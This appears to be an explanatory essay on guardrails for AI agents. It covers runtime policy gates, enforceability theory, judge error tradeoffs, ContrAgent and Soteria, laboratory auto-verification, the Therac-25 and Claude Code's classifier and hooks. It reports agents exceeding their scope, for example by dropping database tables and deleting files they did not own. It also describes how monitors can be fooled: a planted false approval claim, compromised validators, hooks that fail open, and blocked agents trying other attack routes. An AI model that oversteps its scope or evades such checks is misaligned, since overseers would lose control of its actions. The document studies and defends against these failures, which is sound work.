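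In the protected version, the executor requires both the validator's approval and a signed token that is valid for one task and one use. It also checks the action against a separate policy. In the office, such a token could authorise one payment of 740 euros to one supplier, and nobody could reuse it for another invoice.

The researchers replaced the validator with a program that approved everything and could sign its own tokens. They then ran 60 tasks, of which 24 were unsafe, three times. Without the token and policy checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. With both checks it carried out none, although the validator had approved them all. A further run tested each check alone:

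| Checks before the executor acts | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Signed token and policy | 0% |

The token made no difference because the attacker held the signing key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the action, not that the policy permits it. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that case.

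The 0% result shows that the executor enforced its policy, but not that the policy could recognise unsafe tasks, because the policy in the main experiment copied the labels that the researchers used to score the results. A second policy, a list of permitted actions written without access to those labels, also let no unsafe task through. However, the same team wrote the tasks and both policies, and a real office would find it harder to list every safe action in advance.

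The policy never reads retrieved documents, so text in them cannot directly influence its decisions. The classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code similarly reads only the user's requests and the agent's actions. The validator, however, does read text from documents. When the researchers planted a false claim of approval in one, the validator became stricter: it approved no unsafe tasks but also blocked about half of the safe ones. The token and policy could not unblock those safe tasks, because they can only withhold actions that the validator has approved.

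When a added model removed such claims before the validator saw them, false blocks fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped all of those.

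## An email and payments assistant: which rules a runtime check can enforce

A policy check that runs just before an action, like the one in Safin and colleagues' executor, can enforce some rules exactly, others only with errors, and some not at all. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which are which for an assistant that sends email and transfers money. It must follow three rules:

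1. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
3. Send nothing after the user revokes access.

### Violations that show in a finite history

Rules 2 and 3 are easy to check. To enforce the cap in rule 2, a program keeps a running total s for each recipient and day, and blocks a transfer of v if s + v exceeds the cap. The date must come from a clock the assistant cannot change. To enforce rule 3, the program sets a flag when the user revokes access and blocks everything the assistant tries to send afterwards.

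All three rules are what computer scientists call safety properties. Every violation shows in a finite history, and nothing that happens later can undo it. If P is the set of permitted sequences of actions, then for every sequence x outside P there is a number n such that

x₁ x₂ … xₙ followed by y is outside P, for every continuation y.

The rule against sending email after revocation is a safety property, because an email that breaks it stays a violation whatever the assistant does next. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because any finite history can be extended to satisfy it. Even after an unconfirmed payment, the confirmation could still come.

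In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and halting the program before a violation. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps taken so far. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states and moves to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send.

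A runtime monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, "every payment gets a confirmation within ten minutes" is a safety property because a violation is detectable once ten minutes have passed, but a monitor cannot stop time to prevent the violation. It can enforce a limit of ten actions by halting the program before the eleventh.

### Holding a payment until its confirmation

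Ray's gate blocks individual actions instead of ending the run. It must block every violation and leave compliant runs unchanged. Ray proves that a gate can do both only if the rule is a safety property and a program can work out from the history whether the next action would break it.

The confirmation rule shows why. Suppose the assistant proposes an irreversible payment. If the gate allows it and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the money is gone. Blocking the payment could disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have come next. Replacing it with another action could also alter a run that would have followed the rule.

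A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls this kind of monitor an edit automaton. It reports to the program that the payment has gone through but keeps it in quarantine. When the program issues the confirmation, the monitor releases both. If the program never issues one, no money leaves the account. Database transactions work in a similar way.

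The monitor can hold an action and simulate its result only if the program doesn't need a real response from outside. For example, it can't hold a payment if the confirmation has to quote the bank's transaction number, because the bank must process the payment first.

Overlapping payments can block a monitor that must preserve the exact order of actions. Suppose the assistant makes payment 1, then payment 2, then confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed, so the monitor would hold everything forever. Ligatti and colleagues prove this for programs that open and close several resources. If the office doesn't care about the order of unrelated payments, the monitor can avoid the problem by releasing each payment with its own confirmation.

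It may be simpler to stop relying on the agent to send the confirmation. The payment tool could write the confirmation to a queue before it pays, and a conventional program could send it afterwards. The gate's rule then becomes "never pay without a confirmation in the queue", which is a safety property. However, the office now depends on the queue.

### Personal data and the judge's errors

Rule 1 is also a safety property, but a gate can enforce it exactly only if it can identify which emails contain personal data. A lookup can't do this for free text, so a model has to classify the emails, and it will sometimes be wrong.

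Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 would break the rule, and the judge gives each a high, medium or low risk score:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of good actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| Medium | 30% | 1.5% | 20 |
| Low | 10% | 98% | 0.1 |

If the gate blocks high and medium scores, it misses 5 violations (10%) and falsely blocks 199 good actions (2%). Only 45 of the 244 actions it blocks, or 18%, are violations. This share is low because good actions outnumber violations by 199 to 1, not because the judge is especially bad. If false blocks are independent, a task of 20 good steps has a 33% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.98²⁰).

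Blocking only high scores cuts false blocks to about 50 and the chance of interruption to 10%, but the gate misses 20 violations instead of 5.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that the best rule blocks the scores with the highest ratio first. No other rule that uses only these scores gives fewer false blocks for the same share of misses. Ray applies this result to agent guardrails. A wrapper that reprocesses the judge's score, however elaborate, cannot improve on this tradeoff between false blocks and misses. A better judge of the same email might, because the text holds more information than the score, but the text also limits how well any judge can do.

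New information can move the frontier, and rule 1 already provides some. Only an email to an unapproved recipient can break the rule, so a program can clear every other action before the judge sees it. If 90% of the good actions can be cleared this way and the judge's error rates on the rest stay the same, false blocks fall from 199 to about 20, and 69% of alarms are correct.

Extra information helps only if the judge uses it. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls with identical text, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version, where the instruction came from a tool's output, as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored both versions the same in the other 108.

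### A certificate that blocking everything can satisfy

An office might want a guarantee that the gate misses at most 5% of violations. Ray uses a statistical method called conformal calibration, which works like this:

1. Collect n real violations and have the judge score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is 0.05 × (n + 1) rounded down, and block anything that scores at least that much.

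With 99 examples, k is 5. If a new violation comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 5% of the time. The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

With fewer than 19 examples, k is 0 and the gate has to block everything. The certificate still holds because no violation gets through, but the assistant is useless. Longer tasks need far more examples. To keep the risk below 5% over 20 steps, the simplest version allows 0.25% per step, which takes at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this increase, but the office then needs a set of recorded tasks that resemble future ones.

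Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 35 of them attackers' goals. At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. At 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A certificate is therefore of little use unless the false-block rate is reported with it.

The guarantee holds on average over many calibrations, and it lapses if new violations differ from the old ones, which attackers can arrange. Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's approval to the text that the judges read. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate of eight of the eleven judges tested by 20 to 60 percentage points. This attack doesn't affect the cap or the revocation flag, because those checks don't read the text.

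### Why an unguarded agent's logs mislead

An office could count the bad actions a new gate would have blocked in last month's logs, but Ray proves that this cannot, in general, predict how the agent will behave with the gate in place. Suppose two assistants have identical logs, but when a gate blocks an email, one gives up and the other tries to send the data another way. The logs don't show this difference because nothing was blocked while the office collected them.

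Ray therefore reran a small agent with each gate on 949 AgentDojo tasks with attacks hidden in the data. The two gates used different thresholds as well as different judges, so differences in the results can't be attributed to the models alone.

| | No gate | Lenient gate (7B judge) | Strict gate (3B judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 | 30 | 4 |
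| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks because it blocked most actions, including legitimate ones. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

In a second run, Ray compared the same 389 cases with and without each gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 only when it was on. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking an action sometimes leads the agent to carry out a different attack. That is plausible, but chance may explain part of the result, because the number of attacks that succeeded on these cases without a gate also differed between runs, from 45 in the first to 38 in the second.

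### Temporal contracts in ContrAgent

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, enforces rules about the order and number of tool calls without using a model to check them. Each contract has an assumption, which is what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service, and a guarantee, which is what the agent must do when the assumption holds. As with Meyer's preconditions, this separates an agent's fault from a fault in what it received.

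Both parts are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The assistant's confirmation rule would be

G(payment → F confirmation).

A program turns each formula into a small state machine and updates it at every call. The contract has one of three verdicts. IDLE means that the assumption has permanently failed, so the contract no longer applies. FAIL means that the agent has permanently broken the guarantee. ACTIVE covers everything else, including a payment still waiting for its confirmation, so a program must not treat it as a pass. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty, and the verdict becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't perform it. By then the money has gone, which Ray proved is unavoidable. A stricter contract can require the confirmation to be the next action, in which case ContrAgent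 rejects anything else, but it still cannot make an agent act if the agent stops.

The system did well in live tests on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

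The contracts came from the benchmark's own structured procedures, so an office would first have to write its own rules just as precisely. The library also caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded violations by 23 models. Almost all the failures came from missing contracts rather than from the program misreading the calls.

In a replay of old logs, ContrAgent also cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 18.0% to 5.3%. Each replay ended at the first block, so the 5.3% leaves out any attack that might have succeeded if a live agent had tried again.

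### Verified plans in Soteria

A gate that checks one call at a time can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition, and further rules cover sequences of calls. The model writes its plan as a branching program, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model gets the error and revises the plan, up to eight times.

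This handles the confirmation rule better, because the verifier can check a plan's future steps. It would reject any plan with a path that pays without confirming. The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor also checks each call as it happens. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find what else it can do. If a tool's result violates the tool's postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

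He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and found no violations. The monitor is designed to produce this result, since it enforces the same rules the researchers used for scoring. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 20% of tasks had violations when the plans were verified but the monitor was not used.

Task completion is a better test of the plans. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 alongside the best score among four alternatives, one of which had no guardrail.

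| Tasks | Best alternative, ignoring violations | Best alternative, without violations | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the service tasks, Soteria beat the alternatives even when their violations didn't count against them. On the third set, its rules lowered the completion rate below that of an agent without a guardrail. The gain may also be small for weaker models. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three chances to revise a plan, Soteria averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for the best alternative. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 to 34 cents with the alternatives.

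### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a plan obeys the written rules, which may not be the rules the office meant. He and colleagues had a model draft their specifications and then checked each clause by hand, but they still found missing and wrongly encoded rules when they audited the results.

The assistant's rules have gaps of this kind. The cap applies to each recipient, so a fraudster with two accounts can receive twice the limit without breaking the rule. The revocation rule depends on how it defines "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition has to include them all. A gate that blocks the email tool might still let through a calendar invitation with a note in it, or a web request with data in the URL.

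Software can find some mistakes. ContrAgent checks for contracts that contradict each other. For a restricted class of rules, which includes the daily cap and the revocation rule, Ray shows that a program can always work out whether a rule could ever block anything. Counters in this class can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers, among other limits. If rules can use two counters that also go down, no program can answer that question for every set of rules. But a cap of 50,000 euros that should have been 5,000 is consistent and can block things, so it passes both tests.

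The office can find an error like that by testing the rule on particular cases, which is one of the methods Schneider suggests. It could run its rules on last year's payments, including known frauds, and have a clerk review every fraud the rules allow and every ordinary payment they block.

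## Medical software: laboratory results held for review and the Therac-25 proceed key

If the office's rules hold a payment for a clerk to review, the office has to work out what the clerk sees, what happens while the payment waits, and how many reviews the clerk can handle. Hospital laboratories face the same questions with test results, which doctors use to choose treatments. In many laboratories, software now releases results that pass a set of rules and holds the rest for a specialist, a process called automatic verification.

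### Rules for releasing a result

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software applies every relevant rule at once, and a single failure is enough to hold a result. These are the main rules:

- The result must lie within set limits. For most tests, these are the range expected in healthy people, widened by the permitted measurement error.
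- The analyser must not have reported a problem, such as a clotted sample.
- The result must not differ too much from the patient's last one, if there is one from the past 90 days. Laboratories call this a delta check.
- Related results must agree. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it cannot be the larger of the two.

The limit for the delta check, as a percentage change, is

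1.96 × √2 × √(CVₐ² + CVᵥᵥ²),

where CVₐ is the analyser's own variation and CVᵥᵥ is the normal variation within one person. The √2 is there because both measurements vary. A patient whose condition has not changed would exceed the limit about 5% of the time. For potassium the limit is 14.4%, so the software holds a rise from 4.0 to 4.7 even though both values are normal. The office could use a similar rule to catch a total of 8,100 euros from a supplier who usually charges about 800.

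The laboratory also tests control samples with known values. If the results are wrong, automatic release stops for that test. An office could likewise give its agent a few invoices with known totals each morning.

The software handles missing evidence differently depending on the rule. If the analyser can't determine whether something in the blood is interfering with a test, the software fails closed and holds the result. If a patient has no recent result to compare against, the software skips the delta check and relies on the other rules, because failing closed would hold every new patient's results.

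### What happens to a held result

The software sends a held result to a clinical biochemistry specialist, along with the rule that stopped it. If the value is dangerously high or low, staff notify the patient's doctor before verifying the result, so holding the report does not delay the warning. If the laboratory repeats a held test, the new result also goes to the specialist, even if it passes every rule, because a pass after a retry is less trustworthy than a pass on the first attempt.

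ISO 15189 is the international standard for medical laboratories. According to *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023), a guide from Australia's laboratory accreditation body, NATA, a laboratory that amends a record must keep both the original and the new version, and record what was changed, when and by whom. It must also decide how long to keep its records. If faulty work could harm patients, the laboratory must withhold reports, specify who can authorise work to resume, and assess any results already released. It also needs a plan for when the automatic release system fails.

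### Faster results and uncertain error rates

At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, developed similar rules for thyroid tests. Both laboratories reported faster results:

| Tests | Released automatically | Median turnaround before | Median turnaround after |
|---|---|---|---|
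| Çinpolat, emergency | 65% | 47 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Çinpolat, routine | 73% | 80 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Gao and colleagues, thyroid | 78% | 122 minutes | 89 minutes |

The benefit was smaller for the slowest results. In the Turkish laboratory, the share of results that missed the target time fell from 6.4% to 5.8%.

That laboratory released 71% of results automatically but only 21% of tubes, because one tube of blood can produce many results and all of them have to pass. If each result had an independent 71% chance of passing, a tube with five results would pass 18% of the time. Agent tasks with many steps have the same problem.

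Gao and colleagues examined 381 held specimens and found that 9.4% had been stopped only by limits on the normal range, some of which proved too strict. The rest needed a new test or further review, but the researchers do not report how many of these were errors.

Evidence about misses is also limited. Senior staff checked 151 of the 4,540 specimens that the system passed in a trial and found no mistakes. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540 specimens. Çinpolat measured neither misses nor false blocks.

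The Turkish laboratory found some misses during its six months of validation, when the software displayed its verdicts while specialists continued to check results by hand. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply had slightly altered some electrolyte results, but not enough to fail the delta check, so the rules kept passing them. The laboratory then narrowed the limits. This kind of trial is less informative for an agent than for a laboratory, because an agent may try another route when a gate blocks it.

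### A learned rule for blood counts

A laboratory can also train a model to decide which results to hold. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, used 63,201 blood counts from a Thai hospital, of which 30.9% were unfit for automatic release. In most of these, the analyser's count of the different white blood cells disagreed with a manual count. The best model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The table applies the measured error rates to 10,000 blood counts:

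| Method | Held for review | Good results held | Bad results released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's existing rules | 6,512 | 3,762 | 342 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 95% | 4,220 | 1,281 | 153 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 97.5% | 5,160 | 2,145 | 77 |

At either setting, the model let fewer bad results through than the rules did and gave staff less to review. The higher setting caught 76 more bad results than the lower one but required 940 more reviews, or about 12 for each additional bad result caught.

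The model did not use patients' earlier results, so it had no delta check. Its catch rates match their targets almost exactly, which suggests that the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data they used to report performance. It might do slightly worse on new samples.

### How to run a quarantine

To let a reviewer judge a held output, the quarantine should store it with the input it came from, the rule it failed, the time, the number of earlier attempts and what will happen if the reviewer releases it. For the invoice with the delivery charge, the clerk needs the scanned page as well as the totals of 810 and 740. If the clerk corrects a total, the office should keep both the original and the corrected figure, as a laboratory does.

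A quarantine also needs someone responsible for reviewing what it holds. In October 2020, a US veterans' hospital adopted a new electronic records system that moved medical orders to a holding queue when it could not match them to a destination. Hospital staff did not know the queue existed. According to *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders by June 2021. Doctors received no alert, and the orders appeared to have gone through. Reviewers identified 149 cases of patient harm, two of them major. In one, a patient at risk of suicide never received a follow-up psychiatric appointment and later needed hospital care in a crisis.

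The department's deputy secretary objected that about 77% of the orders were radiology studies that were not really unfilled. The inspector general replied that staff still had to deal with each one. Officials had trouble tracking the queue even after the department knew about it. At a meeting in June 2022, one official reported an average of 28 orders in the queue, but inspectors had found 522 that morning.

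The hospital's previous system did not let a doctor sign an invalid order, so the doctor could correct it immediately. Rejecting an output is therefore better than quarantining it when the sender is still present and can fix the problem.

Components that depend on a held output need to receive an explicit "pending" status instead of an empty field or no message. They can then wait or continue without the output, depending on the task. The office's payment tool has to wait, but the monthly summary can go out with a note that one invoice is pending.

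Each held output should have a deadline based on the harm that waiting would cause. For an invoice due on Friday, the office might pass it to a manager on Wednesday if the clerk has not reviewed it. Automatic release at the deadline would let a bad output through just because staff were busy, while automatic deletion could discard a genuine bill. Before releasing an output that has waited for days, the program should repeat any checks whose results may have changed. The office may have removed the vendor from its approved list, or someone may have paid the bill by hand.

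### When the queue grows faster than staff can clear it

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs a day and holds 4% of them, which makes 400 reviews. If staff can manage 120, the number waiting after t days is

(10,000 × 0.04 − 120) × t = 280t.

After 30 days, 8,400 outputs are waiting. If staff review them in order, an output added that day will wait 70 days. To keep up, the office must either hold at most 1.2% of outputs or more than triple its reviewing capacity.

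A deadline limits the length of the queue but does not solve the problem. If every held output expires after a day, staff review 120 of the 400 and the other 280 get whatever outcome the expiry rule sets. The office has then automated 70% of its reviews, perhaps without realising it. If 120 reviews fill an eight-hour day, reviewing all 400 in that time would cut each review from four minutes to 72 seconds.

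Capacity also has to comfortably exceed the average workload, because outputs arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. For a single reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(c − h) working days, where c is the number of reviews the person can do in a day and h is the number of outputs held per day. With c = 120 and an eight-hour day, the average is 24 minutes when h = 100 and four hours when h = 118.

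The Turkish laboratory's software holds about 29% of results for review, or roughly 78,000 of 270,000 a month. Specialists can manage that load because they previously had to verify every result. A team that adds a quarantine to an unreviewed pipeline has no such reviewers, so it should estimate the hold rate on past outputs before turning on the quarantine.

### The Therac-25 proceed key

Reviewers also need to understand why a machine has stopped. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three died from the effects. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

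The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required a beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a metal target and passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons, then quickly corrected it. One part of the software missed the correction, so the turntable position and the beam settings could be inconsistent. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked whether the two matched, a condition Meyer would call an invariant.

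The machine fired, paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The clinic's only explanation was a sheet on the side of the machine, which described this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that the error meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the operator reasonably assumed an underdose and pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was trying to get up when he received a second shock. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later, after an overdose that simulations estimated at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with a prescribed 180.

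The low reading was probably not a valid measurement, because an intense beam can overwhelm the sensors that measure the dose. The software did not warn operators when this happened, so, as on Ariane 5, the recipient got a number instead of an error.

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it would either "suspend", which required a complete reset, or "pause", after which the operator could continue by pressing "P", the proceed key, up to five times. Pauses were common and usually harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If a machine paused ten times a day, an operator would press "P" about 2,500 times in a working year, and if nobody came to harm, each press would make the next seem safer. The Tyler operator had been told in training that an overdose was virtually impossible, and testified to having become insensitive to the messages.

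### Why removing the key was not enough

An operator in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly pressed "P" to proceed while the screen showed "no dose", and the patient received an overdose. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could proceed from five to three, which gave little protection because a single attempt could kill.

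Removing the proceed key would have prevented some repeated exposures but not the first ones. Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again and ran straight to the patient, who still died from the overdose. The dose check stopped the machine only after the beam had fired, so it could not prevent that exposure.

The older Therac-20 had the same software bug, but independent hardware circuits kept its beam from turning on. At a teaching centre in Chicago, students who edited the settings in unusual ways only blew fuses, sometimes three times a week. AECL replaced many of these hardware protections with software in the Therac-25, and its 1983 safety analysis of the machine excluded programming errors.

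One of the software checks failed open. Before treatment, a program repeatedly tested whether the turntable was in position, but it skipped the test if a counter was zero. The counter rose by one on each pass and could not exceed 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed "set" when the counter was zero, and the beam fired with the turntable in the wrong place. The machine paused, and the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86.

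The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pressed AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after dose malfunctions and display clearer messages. In 1987 AECL announced a hardware interlock for the turntable, a separate sensor for its position, and a circuit to shut off the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation. These protections would work even if the software contained other bugs. Similarly, a limit set at the bank would protect the office if its own check on payments were faulty.

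### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, and most systems let them override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Many overrides are sensible, for example when a doctor already plans to monitor the patient. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, and only five studies measured what happened to patients.

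The default affects how people respond. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The hospital used the levels for different kinds of problem, so the default may not explain the whole difference. But more than 52,000 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions, so the reminders mostly gave doctors more messages to dismiss.

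False alarms alone do not explain why the Therac-25's operators kept proceeding. At the Thai hospital, 58% of the blood counts the rules would hold were also false alarms, fit for release. But laboratory specialists review results as part of their job, and the software in the Turkish laboratory shows them which rule failed. The Therac-25 operator had a patient waiting and an unexplained code, and could press one key to continue or call for help. The machine stayed off until someone acted, but continuing took much less effort than investigating. People who approve an agent's actions can be in a similar position, as can pilots who must take over from an autopilot without warning.

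Better information does not always lower the override rate. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs first had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. These doctors knew the risk and overrode the alerts deliberately, whereas someone who presses a familiar key may not have read the message. Both count equally in the override rate, so an office that wants to know whether its clerk reviews held invoices could add some with known errors to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the clerk approves.

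## Claude Code: automatic denials, failed checks and human approval

Developers can come to approve a coding agent's commands as routinely as operators pressed the Therac-25's proceed key. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on the developer's own machine. In Manual mode, the developer must approve most actions that could change something. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans in August 2026. Anthropic says it is the default for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283.

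### Hooks that fail open

A hook is a check that the user writes, usually a script, which Claude Code runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. The script signals its result through its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, 0 means no objection and 2 blocks the call. Any other number normally counts as an error in the hook, and the call goes ahead. Programs conventionally use 1 to report failure, but a hook that returns 1 normally doesn't block the call. The call also goes ahead if the script crashes, exceeds its time limit (ten minutes by default) or has a mistyped path.

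However, a failed hook does not approve the call. Claude Code still applies its other permission rules, so a user in Manual mode gets the usual prompt.

Since version 2.1.295, developers can make a hook fail closed by adding the setting `"onFailure": "block"`. A crash, timeout, missing script or unreadable reply then blocks the call. The setting covers hooks that run a command or send a web request, but hooks that call an MCP tool still fail open. On 3 November, Anthropic (2026) extended the setting to checks that developers write with its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The setting has no effect on hooks that decide whether Claude may stop working, because blocking there would send Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run.

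Failing open is reasonable for a hook that formats code or sends a notification, because its failure shouldn't stop the work, but it is the wrong default for a hook that enforces a policy. A developer can test the setting by pointing the hook at a missing script and confirming that Claude Code blocks a harmless command.

On Windows, the default response to a failed hook can also depend on an installation detail, as with Cloudflare's two proxies. If the developer has not set `onFailure`, a failed hook can block the call while Git Bash (a command shell) is missing, but not after someone installs it.

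### What the classifier reads

Auto mode applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules first. It then approves most read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. An agent can argue persuasively for a dangerous step, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier, and a classifier that read the argument might be misled. A false claim of approval misled most of Ray's judges. Anthropic also withholds tool results because an attacker's text usually enters through them.

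Tests supported this choice. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at recognising overreach. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier loses some context as a result. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or invented it. A command's text also may not show its effects. In two cases from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command overwrote a source file while deploying a project, and the other dropped three database tables during a migration. The paper's own approver uses a sandbox and reads a short report of each command's effects, which exposed both problems. Once the agent received the approver's reasons for blocking the commands, it completed both tasks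 safely. For the migration, it backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses, 52 overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 attempted leaks |
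|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so adding it reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action.

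The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise a forced push that overwrites the project's history.

### Permission that nobody wrote down

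Whether an action is authorised can depend on limits that the user never stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The classifier blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope (46%) and 19 of the 52 that stayed within it (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

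These results are much worse than Anthropic's, probably because of the tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Across the three coding agents in the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output, so a checker couldn't reliably enforce it.

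Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, such as the environment, owner and project. On the same recorded actions, the classifier's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. The agents improved too, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and few users will write instructions that exact.

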